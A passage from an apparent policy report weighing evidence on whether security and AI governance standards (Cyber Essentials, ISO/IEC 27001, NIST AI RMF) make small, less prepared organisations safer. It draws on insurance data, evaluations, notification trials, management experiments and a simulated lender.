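However, each large business deals with far more people, and one faulty system at a bank can affect more people than a thousand lettings agencies have as tenants. Which group causes more harm in total depends on how many people each system affects, how often it goes wrong and whether anyone notices.

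The second half of the objection, that small deployers use AI for less important things, is largely untested. DSIT asked businesses whether they had adopted AI but not what they used it for, and Gradient Flow counted uses without rating their importance. There is some reason to think small deployers' stakes are lower. One small business told DSIT in an interview that its only AI was a chatbot on its website, which it described as "very restricted". But a small firm can also use AI to sort job applications, summarise medical notes or tell a tenant how long she has to move out, and the consequences for the person concerned don't depend on the firm's size.

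## Whether adopters are safer: studies of breaches, insurance claims and audits

A gap in adoption creates a gap in safety only if the standard makes its users safer. The lettings agency loses nothing by ignoring a framework that prevents no mistakes, but if the framework works, the agency's tenants run a risk that the bank's customers don't. In that case, it matters a great deal that large UK firms hold security certificates far more often than micro firms.

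### The 92% figure

In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said the government had always believed that Cyber Essentials improved security and that "we can now prove that it does". As evidence, Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. Another minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated the figure in a written answer to Parliament, *Cybercrime* (2025).

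*A decade of Cyber Essentials* (Anne W, 2024), a blog post by the NCSC's head of industry assurance, attributes the number to the provider of the free insurance bundled with the certificate. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* also reports the number. IASME runs the scheme, so it benefits from good results.

The figure was lower in earlier reviews. The NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) put it at 60% for small and medium-sized firms, and the following year's review put it at 80%. Reductions of 60%, 80% and 92% would mean that uncertified organisations claimed at 2.5, 5 and 12.5 times the rate of certified ones. The scheme's basic controls hardly changed in that period, so it is unlikely to have become five times as effective. The figure may have risen because the number of claims is small. If certified firms would have made 25 claims at the uncertified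 rate, 5 actual claims would give a reduction of 80% and 2 would give 92%.

The comparison group is also odd. For the 80% version, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) describes it as organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. The free policy comes with certification, so the others must have got their cover another way, probably by paying for it. A firm that pays for cyber insurance may expect to need it, and will remember that it has it. A certified firm that ticked a box for free cover may forget about it, or may claim on a bigger policy instead, since the free one pays at most £25,000. Some certified organisations told Pye Tait Consulting that they already had higher cover elsewhere. These differences would lower certified firms' claims relative to the comparison group even if certification prevented no attacks.

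Careful firms may also be more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose, with invented figures, that careful firms make 2 claims per 1,000 firms a year and careless ones make 20, and that 90% of certified firms are careful, compared with 20% of the others. Even if certification had no effect, certified firms would make 77% fewer claims (3.8 per 1,000, against 16.4). To reach the official figure of 92% with the same mix of firms, certification would have to prevent about two thirds of certified firms' claims. The official figure is therefore compatible with a large benefit, but a much smaller benefit could produce it if the two groups differed more.

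Some firms get certified because they have to, which weakens this objection somewhat. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% of users said they first got the certificate because a government contract required it. Comparing these firms' insurance claims with those of volunteers would help separate the effect of the scheme from the effect of already being careful.

The figure also provides very little evidence about large organisations, because only organisations with a turnover under £20 million qualify for the free insurance. In the same survey, 76% of micro users had taken it, compared with 10% of large ones.

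The government could run a better test if it collected the data. Narayan told Parliament that the government knows which organisations hold certificates but not whether they reported an incident in the previous year. According to an older answer on Parallel Parliament, it doesn't hold the number of insurance payouts either.

### The 2024 evaluation

DSIT commissioned Pye Tait Consulting to find out whether Cyber Essentials had made organisations more resilient. In late 2023 Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It also interviewed 33 of the current and former holders.

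The evaluators considered surveying organisations before and after certification, which would have dealt with much of the self-selection, but chose a comparison group because it was quicker. They also decided against measuring the number of successful attacks, since attacks are infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. Their results are therefore mostly opinions:

| Certificate holders, current and former | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
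|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident that the controls had improved their protection | 74% | 85% | 89% | 85% |
| Confident that the controls had helped to reduce their risks | 71% | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| Said the scheme had made them more competitive, at least slightly | 62% | 73% | 78% | 67% |
| Used no other security scheme or standard | 66% | 52% | 48% | 33% |

Micro organisations were the least convinced on both questions about protection, by a statistically significant margin. They were also the most likely to have no other scheme, so they may have had the most to gain. Pye Tait Consulting suggests that larger organisations were more positive because they already worried more about attacks.

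Organisations without a certificate rated their understanding and confidence about as highly as users did. The evaluators attributed this to overconfidence among non-users, which is plausible, but users can be overconfident too. Users also worried more about being attacked (5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for non-users). Certification may have made them more aware of the risk, or organisations that were already worried may have been more likely to apply.

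When Pye Tait Consulting asked Cyber Essentials users whether they would have put the controls in place without the scheme, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If those answers are accurate, the scheme changed very little. But people tend to overestimate how well they would have behaved, and at least one large business said in an interview that it found 500 to 600 outdated machines only because of the scheme.

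The sample also has weaknesses. IASME and the firms that issue certificates sent the link to the users' survey, so nobody knows how many people received it, and those who answered may have been the more satisfied customers. Only 6% of the uncertified organisations the researchers telephoned took part.

The evaluation gives little support to the claim in Clark's speech that organisations requiring certificates from third parties "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". One wealth manager does report a large fall, but only 8% of the users who answered Pye Tait Consulting's question had noticed a reduction, while 35% had not and 57% couldn't tell.

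Technical research that the evaluation cites gives stronger evidence for the controls themselves. In 2015 Jose Such and colleagues analysed 200 security flaws that an attacker could exploit over the internet, and concluded that the five controls would deal with 99% of them. Four years later they looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms and found 137 flaws that applied to at least one of them. The controls fully dealt with 69% of these flaws and partly with another 29%. These results apply when a firm keeps the controls in place, and the studies don't show whether certified firms do so all year. They also don't cover cases where an employee is tricked into paying a false invoice.

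### ISO/IEC 27001, breaches and share prices

Neil Doherty and Heather Fulford surveyed 219 large UK organisations for *Do Information Security Policies Reduce the Incidence of Security Breaches* (2005). Organisations with a formal security policy did not report significantly fewer or significantly less severe breaches than those without one. This is indirect evidence about ISO/IEC 27001, because a written policy is only one part of what the standard requires.

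A study of that size could also miss a real benefit. Suppose 2% of uncertified firms have a serious breach each year and certification cuts that to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 2,300 firms in each group. Minor breaches are easier to study because they are more common, but DSIT warns that its survey can count only the attacks that organisations spotted and were willing to report.

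Studies that start from known breaches don't need a huge sample, but they need a comparison group of organisations that weren't breached. Pandey's thesis on ISO/IEC 27001 compared certified and uncertified organisations among 40 major breaches and picked out access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to prevention. All 40 organisations had been breached, so the comparison can't show whether certification makes a breach less likely. A certification rate of a quarter among them, for example, would suggest no effect if the rate among similar unbreached organisations were also a quarter, but a strong protective effect if it were half.

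Most research on the results of certification has looked at financial results instead of security. An event study compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price one would expect from the rest of the market. If a share normally moves with the market, and rises 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, the "abnormal" return is 0.5%. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm* (Deane and colleagues, 2019) found a positive and statistically significant abnormal return across 111 announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Two earlier studies of only 32 and 25 firms, which Özmen and colleagues summarise, found no significant gain.

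Even a reliable rise in the share price wouldn't show that a company had become more secure. Investors can read the press release but can't inspect the company's security. They may expect the certificate to bring in customers who insist on one, which would raise profits whether or not security improved. The problem is worse for Cyber Essentials because some government contracts require it. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), which examines both certificates, notes that bidders for government contracts don't need ISO/IEC 27001.

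Profits raise the same difficulty. Podrecca (2023), in *ISO/IEC 27001*, studied 143 US-listed companies and concluded that investment in security pays off financially. Özmen and colleagues describe the gains as mainly in profitability and labour productivity. A company can earn more because its certificate reassures buyers. The lettings agency has no shares to trade and no such buyers, so it would gain nothing that way.

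### Which controls go with fewer claims

Insurers have better data than most researchers because they know what applicants said about their security and who later made a claim. A fall in claims across the whole market, though, is weak evidence that adopters are safer. Insurance Times' *Cyber insurance claims down 20% year-on-year* reports that UK claims fell by 20% between 2023 and 2024 and quotes an industry leader who credits better security. But claims were still about a third higher than in the three years before 2023, and attackers may have changed their targets.

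Comparing policyholders with and without a particular control is more useful. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023), in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments*, matched its clients' security questionnaires to their claims. Organisations that hardened their systems, by applying secure settings and switching off what they didn't need, were almost six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Those that installed fixes for serious flaws within seven days had roughly half the risk, but only 24% of organisations did so. Both practices resemble controls in Cyber Essentials, which supports the scheme's choice of basics.

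The link was much weaker for two-factor authentication, with organisations that used it only about 1.4 times less likely to have an incident. Yet *How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?*, a 2023 study of individual accounts by Lucas Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft, found that it cut the risk of compromise by more than 99%. Both results can be true. An attacker needs only one unprotected account, or a route that doesn't involve a password, so a firm that protects most of its accounts may gain far less than the account figures suggest.

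Applicants may exaggerate on questionnaires to get cheaper cover, so some insurers scan their customers' systems from outside. Coalition's *2024 Cyber Claims Report* found that policyholders whose remote-desktop software was open to the internet were 2.5 times as likely to claim. Those with one brand of internet-facing firewall were nearly five times as likely, although a firewall is itself a basic control. Scans can't rule out that these firms were careless in other ways that led to claims. But advice based on these findings would be short enough for the lettings agency to give to its IT provider.

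### Certificates without changed practice

Symbolic adoption, where organisations take on only a standard's paperwork, would also leave adopters no safer. It is easier to study in pollution than in security, because US law has required large industrial plants to report their toxic releases every year since the late 1980s, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme, while security has no equivalent record.

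The best-known case is Responsible Care, which the main trade association of the US chemical industry started after the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster. Members promised to follow codes of environmental and safety management, but in the early years nobody outside the company checked, and the association didn't expel members that fell short. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared them with those of similarly sized plants in the same industry. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

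Selection seems to have worked in the opposite direction from the one suspected in the insurance data. In a 2003 comparison of trade association programmes, Lenox and Jennifer Nash found that heavier polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care. These companies had the most to gain from appearing clean. Lenox and Nash argued that a programme needs real sanctions to keep them out. When worse performers are more likely to adopt a standard, a simple comparison of adopters with non-adopters makes the standard look worse than it is.

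Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) also found that Responsible Care raised members' pollution relative to similar plants, but in a companion study they found that it cut industrial accidents considerably. Members may have tried harder to prevent explosions, which stop production and make the news, than to prevent slow releases of pollution. Similarly, a deployer might use an AI standard to prevent embarrassing chatbot replies while paying less attention to errors that only a tenant would notice.

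ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, requires audits, and companies need an outside auditor to be certified. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with environmental law. They corrected statistically for the kinds of facility that tend to join, though such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann (2011) found that certified facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly performed better than those that had implemented it poorly.

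Outside audits help only if auditors are willing to report failures. In Gujarat, India, plants had to pay for a pollution audit and chose their own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) retested the plants and found that 59% exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while auditors had reported 7%. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported much more honestly and the plants cut their pollution.

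Firms that want ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or Cyber Essentials certification choose and pay their assessor. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* brochure gives a failure rate of 1.1% for the basic certificate, for which an assessor reviews the firm's self-assessment. The low rate need not mean that assessment is lax, because applicants can fix problems before they submit. But one manufacturer told Pye Tait Consulting that after it passed the basic version, the independent tests for Cyber Essentials Plus found faults it needed to fix.

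An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't guarantee that an organisation has basic security controls. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that had the certificate but had never held Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the standard's focus on management rather than particular controls.

There is some evidence of symbolic adoption in security itself. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce data breaches, and it helped less at hospitals that the researchers classed as symbolic adopters. They based this label on hospital characteristics rather than on observing staff, so it is approximate.

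### Whether mature adopters gain more

If a standard helps mature organisations most, it would widen the gap even if mature and immature organisations adopted it at the same rate. The theory of absorptive capacity suggests that mature organisations do benefit most, while the "old news" argument suggests that immature ones gain more because much of the advice is new to them.

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, 2013) uses data from 243 US hospitals to compare those with mature security operations to the rest. Better compliance with regulations significantly improved actual security at the immature hospitals but made no difference at the mature ones, which were presumably already doing what the rules asked.

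This finding is the most direct support for the view that a basic standard can narrow a gap, provided that laggards follow it. It covers one sector at one time, and the hospitals rated their own compliance. The rules were also legally binding, and an immature hospital may try harder to follow them than it would to follow voluntary guidance.

Pye Tait Consulting's results suggest the opposite, since micro organisations were the least confident that the controls had helped. But these are opinions, not measurements of protection, and a firm with nobody to explain the controls may find it hard to tell whether they are working.

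### Outcomes of AI frameworks

The surveys of AI deployers count policies, training and safeguards, but not wrong answers or people harmed. Claims that following an AI framework makes a deployer safer therefore rest mostly on analogy and on how plausible the advice is.

Repeating the security studies for AI would be difficult because researchers would need a register of AI RMF users and a measure of harm that works equally well for large and small deployers. Public databases of AI incidents draw heavily on news reports, so they would probably include a bank's faulty chatbot but miss a lettings agency's, making the bank look more dangerous.

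Basic AI controls are also less certain to work than basic security controls. A common one is to have a person review the output. Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on such oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded from the research that people are mostly unable to perform it as intended. The agency could follow its guidance exactly, with a colleague reading every draft, and still send tenants the wrong notice period.

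Planting errors would be a more direct test than counting incidents. An auditor could slip ten faulty drafts into a week's correspondence, count how many the staff catch before they are sent, and do the same at the bank. Repeating the test a few months after each organisation adopted a framework would show whether its staff had become better at catching mistakes, but a fair comparison would also need similar organisations that had adopted no framework.

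## Whether better guidance reaches the least prepared: controlled experiments

Governments can't give a twelve-person lettings agency more staff, but they can rewrite their advice. If the office manager ignores safety guidance because it is long and vague, a shorter, more specific version should help. The NCSC watched small organisations use its website and found that users skimmed pages, moved on to other topics and sometimes wrongly believed they had already taken a recommended measure. It then tested whether clearer security advice would help.

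### The UK toolkit trial

NCSC's *Motivating small organisations to take action* describes a trial with 67 microbusinesses. Some received the existing Small Business Guide. Others received a new web article that broke the advice into short actions. The rest used an interactive, game-like toolkit of short actions, in which they ticked off each step and earned rewards for progress. All of them had two weeks to complete as many of about 17 steps as they liked, on subjects such as securing email accounts and using a password manager.

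| | Existing guide | Rewritten guidance | Toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed, on average | 1.38 | 1.48 | 4.00 |
| Share of the 17 steps | 8% | 9% | 24% |
| Net Promoter Score (willingness to recommend, −100 to 100) | 23 | 19 | 48 |

Rewriting the advice raised the average number of completed steps by 0.1, and users were slightly less willing to recommend the new article than the old guide. The toolkit raised the average by more than 2.5 steps. Its users told the NCSC that marking actions as complete kept them going, so motivation may have been a bigger obstacle than understanding. This is evidence against the idea that plainer wording alone would raise a less prepared firm's absorptive capacity. Even with the toolkit, the average firm left 13 of the 17 steps undone.

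The trial has several weaknesses. Each group had only about 22 firms, and the NCSC doesn't say whether it assigned them at random. It also paid the participants. The firms reported their own progress, and a tool that rewards people for ticking off tasks may lead them to report tasks they haven't done.

The NCSC then opened a longer version of the toolkit, with about 30 steps, to organisations it didn't pay. The toolkit had about 2,500 visitors in five months, and those who completed at least one step completed 7.9 on average. The NCSC compares this with the 4.0 steps in the paid trial, but the 7.9 excludes visitors who completed none, and the NCSC doesn't report how many there were. If 500 visitors completed at least one step, for example, the average across all visitors would be 1.6. The active users completed about the same share of the available steps as the paid firms (26% against 24%).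 This stage had no comparison group.

The NCSC tested whether firms had really done the steps they ticked by recruiting six microbusinesses, giving them a week with the toolkit and then sending an adviser. The firms marked 133 steps as "done" or "already done", and the adviser judged 93% of these correct. This suggests that ordinary owners can follow short instructions without help, at least for measures such as switching on two-factor authentication. But the firms averaged about 22 steps each, several times what other users managed, so they were either unusually diligent or had done much of the work before they saw the toolkit.

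In each study, the firms had agreed to take part or had come to the toolkit by themselves. The NCSC interviewed 21 users of the unpaid version and found many already wanted to improve their security. About a fifth of all users came through one support network for small firms, and the NCSC suspects that some of them had recently suffered an attack. It now sorts small organisations into "unengaged", "curious but uncertain", "explorers" and "proactive protectors", and thinks the people who use its material mostly belong to the last two groups. It also concludes that the approach is "effective for a typically uninterested audience", but it did not test this.

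The larger problem is the toolkit's limited reach. The NCSC released it to the public in October 2025 and aimed to get it to about 20,000 small organisations by April 2026. The UK has about 5.5 million organisations with fewer than 50 employees, so the target was about one in 275. If all 20,000 gained the 2.6 steps seen in the paid trial, the average across all small organisations would rise by about a hundredth of a step.

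In November 2025 the UK government's *ministerial letter on cyber security to small businesses* recommended the toolkit and asked trade bodies to pass the message to their members. That could reach the lettings agency if it belongs to a trade body and somebody opens the email. In early 2020 BETA, an Australian government team, ran a randomised trial of security alert emails. Icons showing an alert's urgency led more people to open it, and a banner asking readers to share the alert led more of them to forward it. Those readers had all subscribed to the alerts, so the better design mostly helped people who had already asked for advice. Forwarded alerts could also help other people, if those people act on them.

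### Telling an organisation about a specific flaw

Researchers can avoid the volunteer problem by looking for a fault from outside and writing to whoever is responsible for it. The recipients haven't asked for help and all have something to fix, so they are closer to the laggards than the NCSC's users were.

*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021) studied 1,359 operators of German websites that exposed private files or technical details by mistake. The operators were randomly assigned to receive an email, a letter or nothing. Within a month, 48.9% of the notified operators had fixed every fault, compared with 4.3% of those who received nothing. The rate was 59.0% for letters and 40.0% for emails. Sending 500 letters required about €400 and five hours' work, so each additional fix cost less than €1.50 in postage and materials, though somebody also had to look up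 all the addresses by hand.

The effect is large partly because the fix was often easy. About 88% of the notified operators had left a page of technical information open to the public, and they could solve the problem by deleting one file. Half of the messages also described how an attacker could use the flaw, but this didn't help. Among letters, it lowered the share of operators who fixed the flaw from 64.3% to 51.9%. Maass and colleagues can't explain the drop, but suggest that recipients may have mistaken the description for a scammer's pressure tactic.

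Of the 305 operators who showed they had noticed the message by replying or opening an online tool for checking their site, 85% of the email group and 90% of the letter group fixed everything. People who reply to a stranger's warning are more conscientious than average, so the others wouldn't fix their sites at the same rate even if the message reached them. Still, many of them may never have read it.

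Later interviews with website owners support that explanation. In *I believe it's incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026) studied sites that attackers had already got into and were using to send visitors to fake shops. They arranged for 581 German website owners to receive an email from a university, their hosting company or the federal cyber security agency. After eight weeks and one reminder, 42% had fixed the problem. On average, the notified sites took about 40 days of the 56-day study to recover, compared with 52 days for 205 sites whose owners received no message. Neither the sender nor the wording made a significant difference.

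The wording was assigned at random, but the comparison with unnotified sites was only partly randomized. The researchers always notified schools, hospitals, doctors and lawyers, for ethical reasons, and hosting companies wrote to their own customers.

Hennig and colleagues then telephoned owners who had done nothing. Of the 168 who spoke to them but declined a full interview, 75 didn't know about the email. Of the 42 who gave an interview, 28 had read it, but 11 took it for spam and nine didn't think the problem was important enough to act on immediately. One of the nine ran a web agency that was too busy with paying clients to repair its own site. The agency had the skill it needed, so a simpler guide would not have helped.

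Response rates vary widely with the flaw. According to Hennig and colleagues, earlier researchers got 17% of owners to fix a flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and 24% to hide source code that anybody could download. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) reports that 29.6% of malicious documents disappeared from sites whose operators got a warning, compared with 6.1% elsewhere. The highest rates came from *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, a randomised trial on 4,754 websites that exposed their owners to legal liability over data protection. Between 34% and 76% of owners complied, depending on who wrote to them, how and in what terms, and messages that mentioned the law did especially well.

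Vallet and Monnier (2026), in *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, found no effect. They scanned 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations in March 2026 and emailed reports about 43 of their domains. By November, 52% of the serious flaws were gone where somebody had received a report and 54% where nobody had. The researchers did not choose the recipients at random, and they could recheck only 44 flaws in one group and 35 in the other. The eight-month wait may also have hidden an effect. If a warning only brings forward repairs that routine maintenance would have made anyway, a check after one month, as in the German trial, would detect the difference, but a check after eight might not.

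These studies can't show whether notification narrows the gap between mature and immature organisations, because they rarely record how mature each organisation is. Hennig and colleagues had no data on the size of the businesses behind the websites. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, tested redesigned alerts against the NCSC's existing ones on UK businesses, but the small number of businesses limited the trial.

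Warnings can also reach someone who thinks the problem is somebody else's responsibility. In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) found that hosting companies that receive such reports often treat faults in a website as the customer's responsibility and blame customers for neglect. The executives who hold AI developers responsible for the risks of generative AI similarly put the responsibility on the other party, in their case the provider.

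The method could also be used on some AI systems. A researcher or regulator could ask the chatbot on a lettings agency's website how much notice a landlord must give and, if the answer is wrong, send it to the agency. Such a warning would be cheap, specific and hard to dismiss as irrelevant. But outsiders can't see the replies that staff draft with an AI assistant and send by email, and deleting a file is much easier than changing how a whole office checks its letters.

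### Hands-on help with management

Monitoring an AI assistant is an ongoing routine, so trials of management advice may be a better guide than trials of one-off repairs. In the best-known trial, reported in *Does Management Matter? Evidence from India* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave free consulting to textile plants near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month examining how each plant ran. They then spent four more months helping a randomly chosen treatment group adopt 38 practices, such as recording defects and tracking stock.

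The treatment plants, which had help making changes as well as a diagnosis, raised their use of the practices by about 38 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the plants that had only the diagnosis. Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not known about the practices or had not believed they would be profitable, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of firms that can't see the value of what they are missing.

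Each treatment plant got roughly 780 hours of that consulting help, about five months of one person's full-time work. The firms had around 270 employees on average, which would count as large in UK statistics. They were also volunteers, since only 17 of the 66 firms the researchers approached agreed to commit their senior managers' time.

When Bloom and colleagues returned nine years later, the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had taken up but were still well ahead of the others. Two of the main reasons for dropping practices were that managers had left and directors had no time. Few practices had spread to other firms in the study, so a government trying to improve the weakest firms this way could not count on the firms it helped to pass the practices on.

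Very small firms seem to retain less of the advice they receive. Dean Karlan, Ryan Knight and Christopher Udry arranged for consultants from an international firm to advise tailors in Accra, Ghana, most of whom had only a few workers. The tailors changed their practices at first, but their profits did not rise on average, and within about a year they had returned to their old practices. That may have been the right decision if the advice suited larger businesses. The effects of short interventions fade among employees too. Innovation Growth Lab's *Enhanced cybersecurity of SMEs* summarises a large field experiment in small and medium-sized firms, where a phishing test (a harmless imitation of a scam email) made staff more careful in the short term but not later.

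Help can cost less than it did in India. In Colombia, Leonardo Iacovone, William Maloney and David McKenzie compared individual consulting for makers of vehicle parts with consulting for small groups of firms. Both improved management practices by roughly 8 to 10 percentage points, but group consulting cost about a third as much. In Nigeria, Stephen Anderson and McKenzie tested whether owners of small firms needed to learn marketing and accounting themselves. Firms that got a specialist to do this work improved at least as much as those with a consultant, at half the cost, and more than those whose owners took a training course.

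The Nigerian result is more hopeful for the lettings agency. It suggests paying someone who already knows how to check AI drafts to come in once a month, instead of training the office manager to do it. But the practices in all these trials were meant to make money for the firm. Checking letters to tenants earns the agency nothing, so the habit would probably lapse sooner.

### The AI RMF in a simulated lender

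No comparable experiment has introduced the AI RMF in randomly chosen firms. The closest is a lending simulation by Simons and Broniatowski, in which GPT-5.5 played a senior executive, a divisional executive, a middle manager or the system's owner, and applied the framework to either a credit-scoring model or an assistant for loan officers.

Each role also faced one of three awkward cases: a borderline refusal with a weak justification, signs that a protected group was getting worse results, or staff who had come to rely on the tool in unplanned ways. The researchers ran each of the 24 combinations five times, and a model scored the responses against a fixed list of criteria.

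All 120 responses got full marks for turning the framework into tasks that suited the role. Scores differed on whether those tasks produced governance value, meaning that a warning reached someone who could act on it and the decision got back to the people who had to carry it out.

| Simulated role | Responses with strong governance value |
|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 of 30 |
| Divisional executive | 18 of 30 |
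| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

Responses for the two tools did about equally well on this measure (27 of 60 for the scoring model and 30 of 60 for the assistant). But 17 of 60 responses for the scoring model would plausibly reduce a risk to the lender or its customers, compared with 5 of 60 for the assistant. Somebody can adjust a scoring model's thresholds, but no similar setting controls how much loan officers rely on an assistant. In the case about staff relying on the tool too much, none of the 20 responses for the assistant would plausibly reduce risk, even though most described the problem well.

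The experiment's design explains part of the pattern. A senior executive has authority by definition, so a criterion that rewards a connection to authority will favour that role. The scoring was also strict, because each response received the lowest of its four component marks, so one low mark was enough to fail it. Simons and Broniatowski accept that the result shows who has authority, not that executives reason better.

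The statistical tests show that the differences between roles are too large to be random variation in what GPT-5.5 writes. They can't show how often real middle managers fail to get a warning to the top, because the thirty responses all come from one model instead of thirty lenders. If the model reproduces a cliché about powerless middle managers, the cliché will appear in all thirty responses, and a second model may rate it as convincing. No human rater checked the scores.

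A simulation is still useful for finding where a document gives its readers too little guidance, before anyone pays for a trial with people. This one suggests that NIST should state which decision each activity serves and who can make it. It also gives a reason to doubt that training alone would help. The simulated staff understood the framework perfectly and knew exactly who had the power to decide, which real employees often don't, yet most of them still made no progress.

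The result may be more encouraging for the lettings agency than for a large lender. The agency's office manager looks after the assistant and sits a few metres from the owner, so the manager can pass on a warning directly. Small firms lack skill and time more often than they lack access to the person in charge. But if the owner isn't interested, the manager has nobody else to ask.

### AI advisers in place of missing expertise

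The simulation also produced a more encouraging finding, which its designers weren't looking for. If a language model can turn the AI RMF into sensible tasks for any role, the office manager could ask one to do it for the agency. The advice would be almost free, and it might give her the kind of help the bank's risk officer gets by forwarding a difficult paragraph to a colleague.

The best-known trial of an AI adviser had a discouraging result, though it is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 640 small-business owners in Kenya either a standard business guide or an adviser based on GPT-4 that answered their questions over WhatsApp. Over five months, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profits on average, but it widened the gap between owners. Those whose businesses had been doing well gained roughly 15% to 20%, while those whose businesses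 had been doing badly ended up about 8% to 10% worse off.

Models have improved greatly since then, so the size of those effects is weak evidence about an adviser today. The explanation for them may hold up better. In a later draft, the researchers found that strong and weak owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, and attributed the difference in results to which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. A better model gives fewer bad suggestions, but an owner still has to judge which of several good ones fits the business.

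Research published in 2025 points the other way. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents gained little. The assistant narrowed a gap in skill, but the company had chosen the task, and the assistant was trained on the company's own conversations. Nobody has chosen the task or trained an assistant for the agency's office manager, who would have to work out what to ask.

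In a randomised trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35%, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they normally would. The main difficulty was in asking, because users left out important details. They also sometimes overlooked the right answer when the model gave it. The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones are better at asking for missing details.

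The office manager could make the same mistake. She might ask whether the agency's use of AI is safe and describe the rule that somebody reads every draft, not knowing that whoever covers the front desk on Fridays doesn't. An adviser that only answers questions can't correct for that. One with access to the agency's outgoing mail could detect that Friday's replies go out within seconds of the assistant writing them. None of these trials tested an adviser like that or measured safety practice, so the effect on the least prepared deployers is a guess. The agency would also have to trust one AI system to check another, and nobody on the staff could tell when the checker was wrong.

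## Legal duties and buyers' requirements: evidence from policy evaluations

Laws and customers' contracts are harder to ignore than guidance, warning letters or offers of free consultancy, so compulsion might reach the less mature organisations that advice misses. But compliance costs money, and a small firm that can't afford it may buy a certificate without changing its practices, give up that line of work or close.

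### Government contracts in the UK

Since 2014, the UK government has required Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts, mainly those involving what the NCSC calls "sensitive and personal information". The rule affects only firms that want those contracts, so it doesn't apply to a lettings agency that never sells to the government.

The rule strongly influences firms that want public sector work. Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 575 current and former certificate holders for the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation* (2023), and 34% gave a public sector contract as their main reason for getting certified, the most common answer. Micro businesses in particular cared less about improving their own security and more about what customers or contracts demanded. The evaluators worried that firms would see the scheme as a "hoop to jump through".

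A firm can certify to win a contract and still become more secure. In the same survey, 71% of users said the process had improved their awareness and understanding of security, and 52% said they could reduce their risks better as a result. These are opinions, and the sample included only 47 firms that had dropped out. Nearly half of those had left after their first year. The most common reasons for leaving were the difficulty of keeping up with changes to the controls (28%), the expense (23%) and the time (19%).

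Users spent £4,941 on average, including consultants, new equipment and software. That would be about £410 per employee for the twelve-person agency, although it would probably pay less because the average includes much larger organisations. Micro and large organisations found the controls less suitable than other users did. Large organisations struggled to apply them across complicated networks, while micro organisations lacked money, time and expertise.

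The evaluators also phoned 74 organisations that had never held a certificate. Almost two thirds had not heard of the scheme. When asked what would make them consider it, 58% chose a contract they wanted to work on, 47% a customer's requirement and 35% a request from their own senior leaders. Saying this is easier than paying for a certificate, and with 74 answers the margin of error is about 11 points. Still, the order matches Mirtsch's finding that German organisations without ISO/IEC 27001 most often said their customers didn't ask for it.

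Most buyers still don't ask. Only 6% of UK businesses assess the security risks in their wider supply chain, according to Clark's speech.

### One buyer and 2,800 small firms

A private buyer has gone much further than the government. The wealth manager St. James's Place sells its services through a network of more than 2,800 independent businesses that carry its brand. It was already looking for a common security standard in 2016, and it told IASME that its main difficulty was checking that every business had strong enough controls. In 2023 it began to require Cyber Essentials Plus, the version with an independent technical audit. Its head of cyber security later reported that security incidents had fallen by around 80%, which Government Technology's *Ten years of Cyber Essentials* presents as compelling evidence for the scheme.

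One weakness of the 92% figure for insurance claims is that it compares firms that chose to get a certificate with firms that didn't. The St. James's Place case avoids this because the company required its whole network to certify, including careless partners. The audit also makes it harder to pass on paperwork alone.

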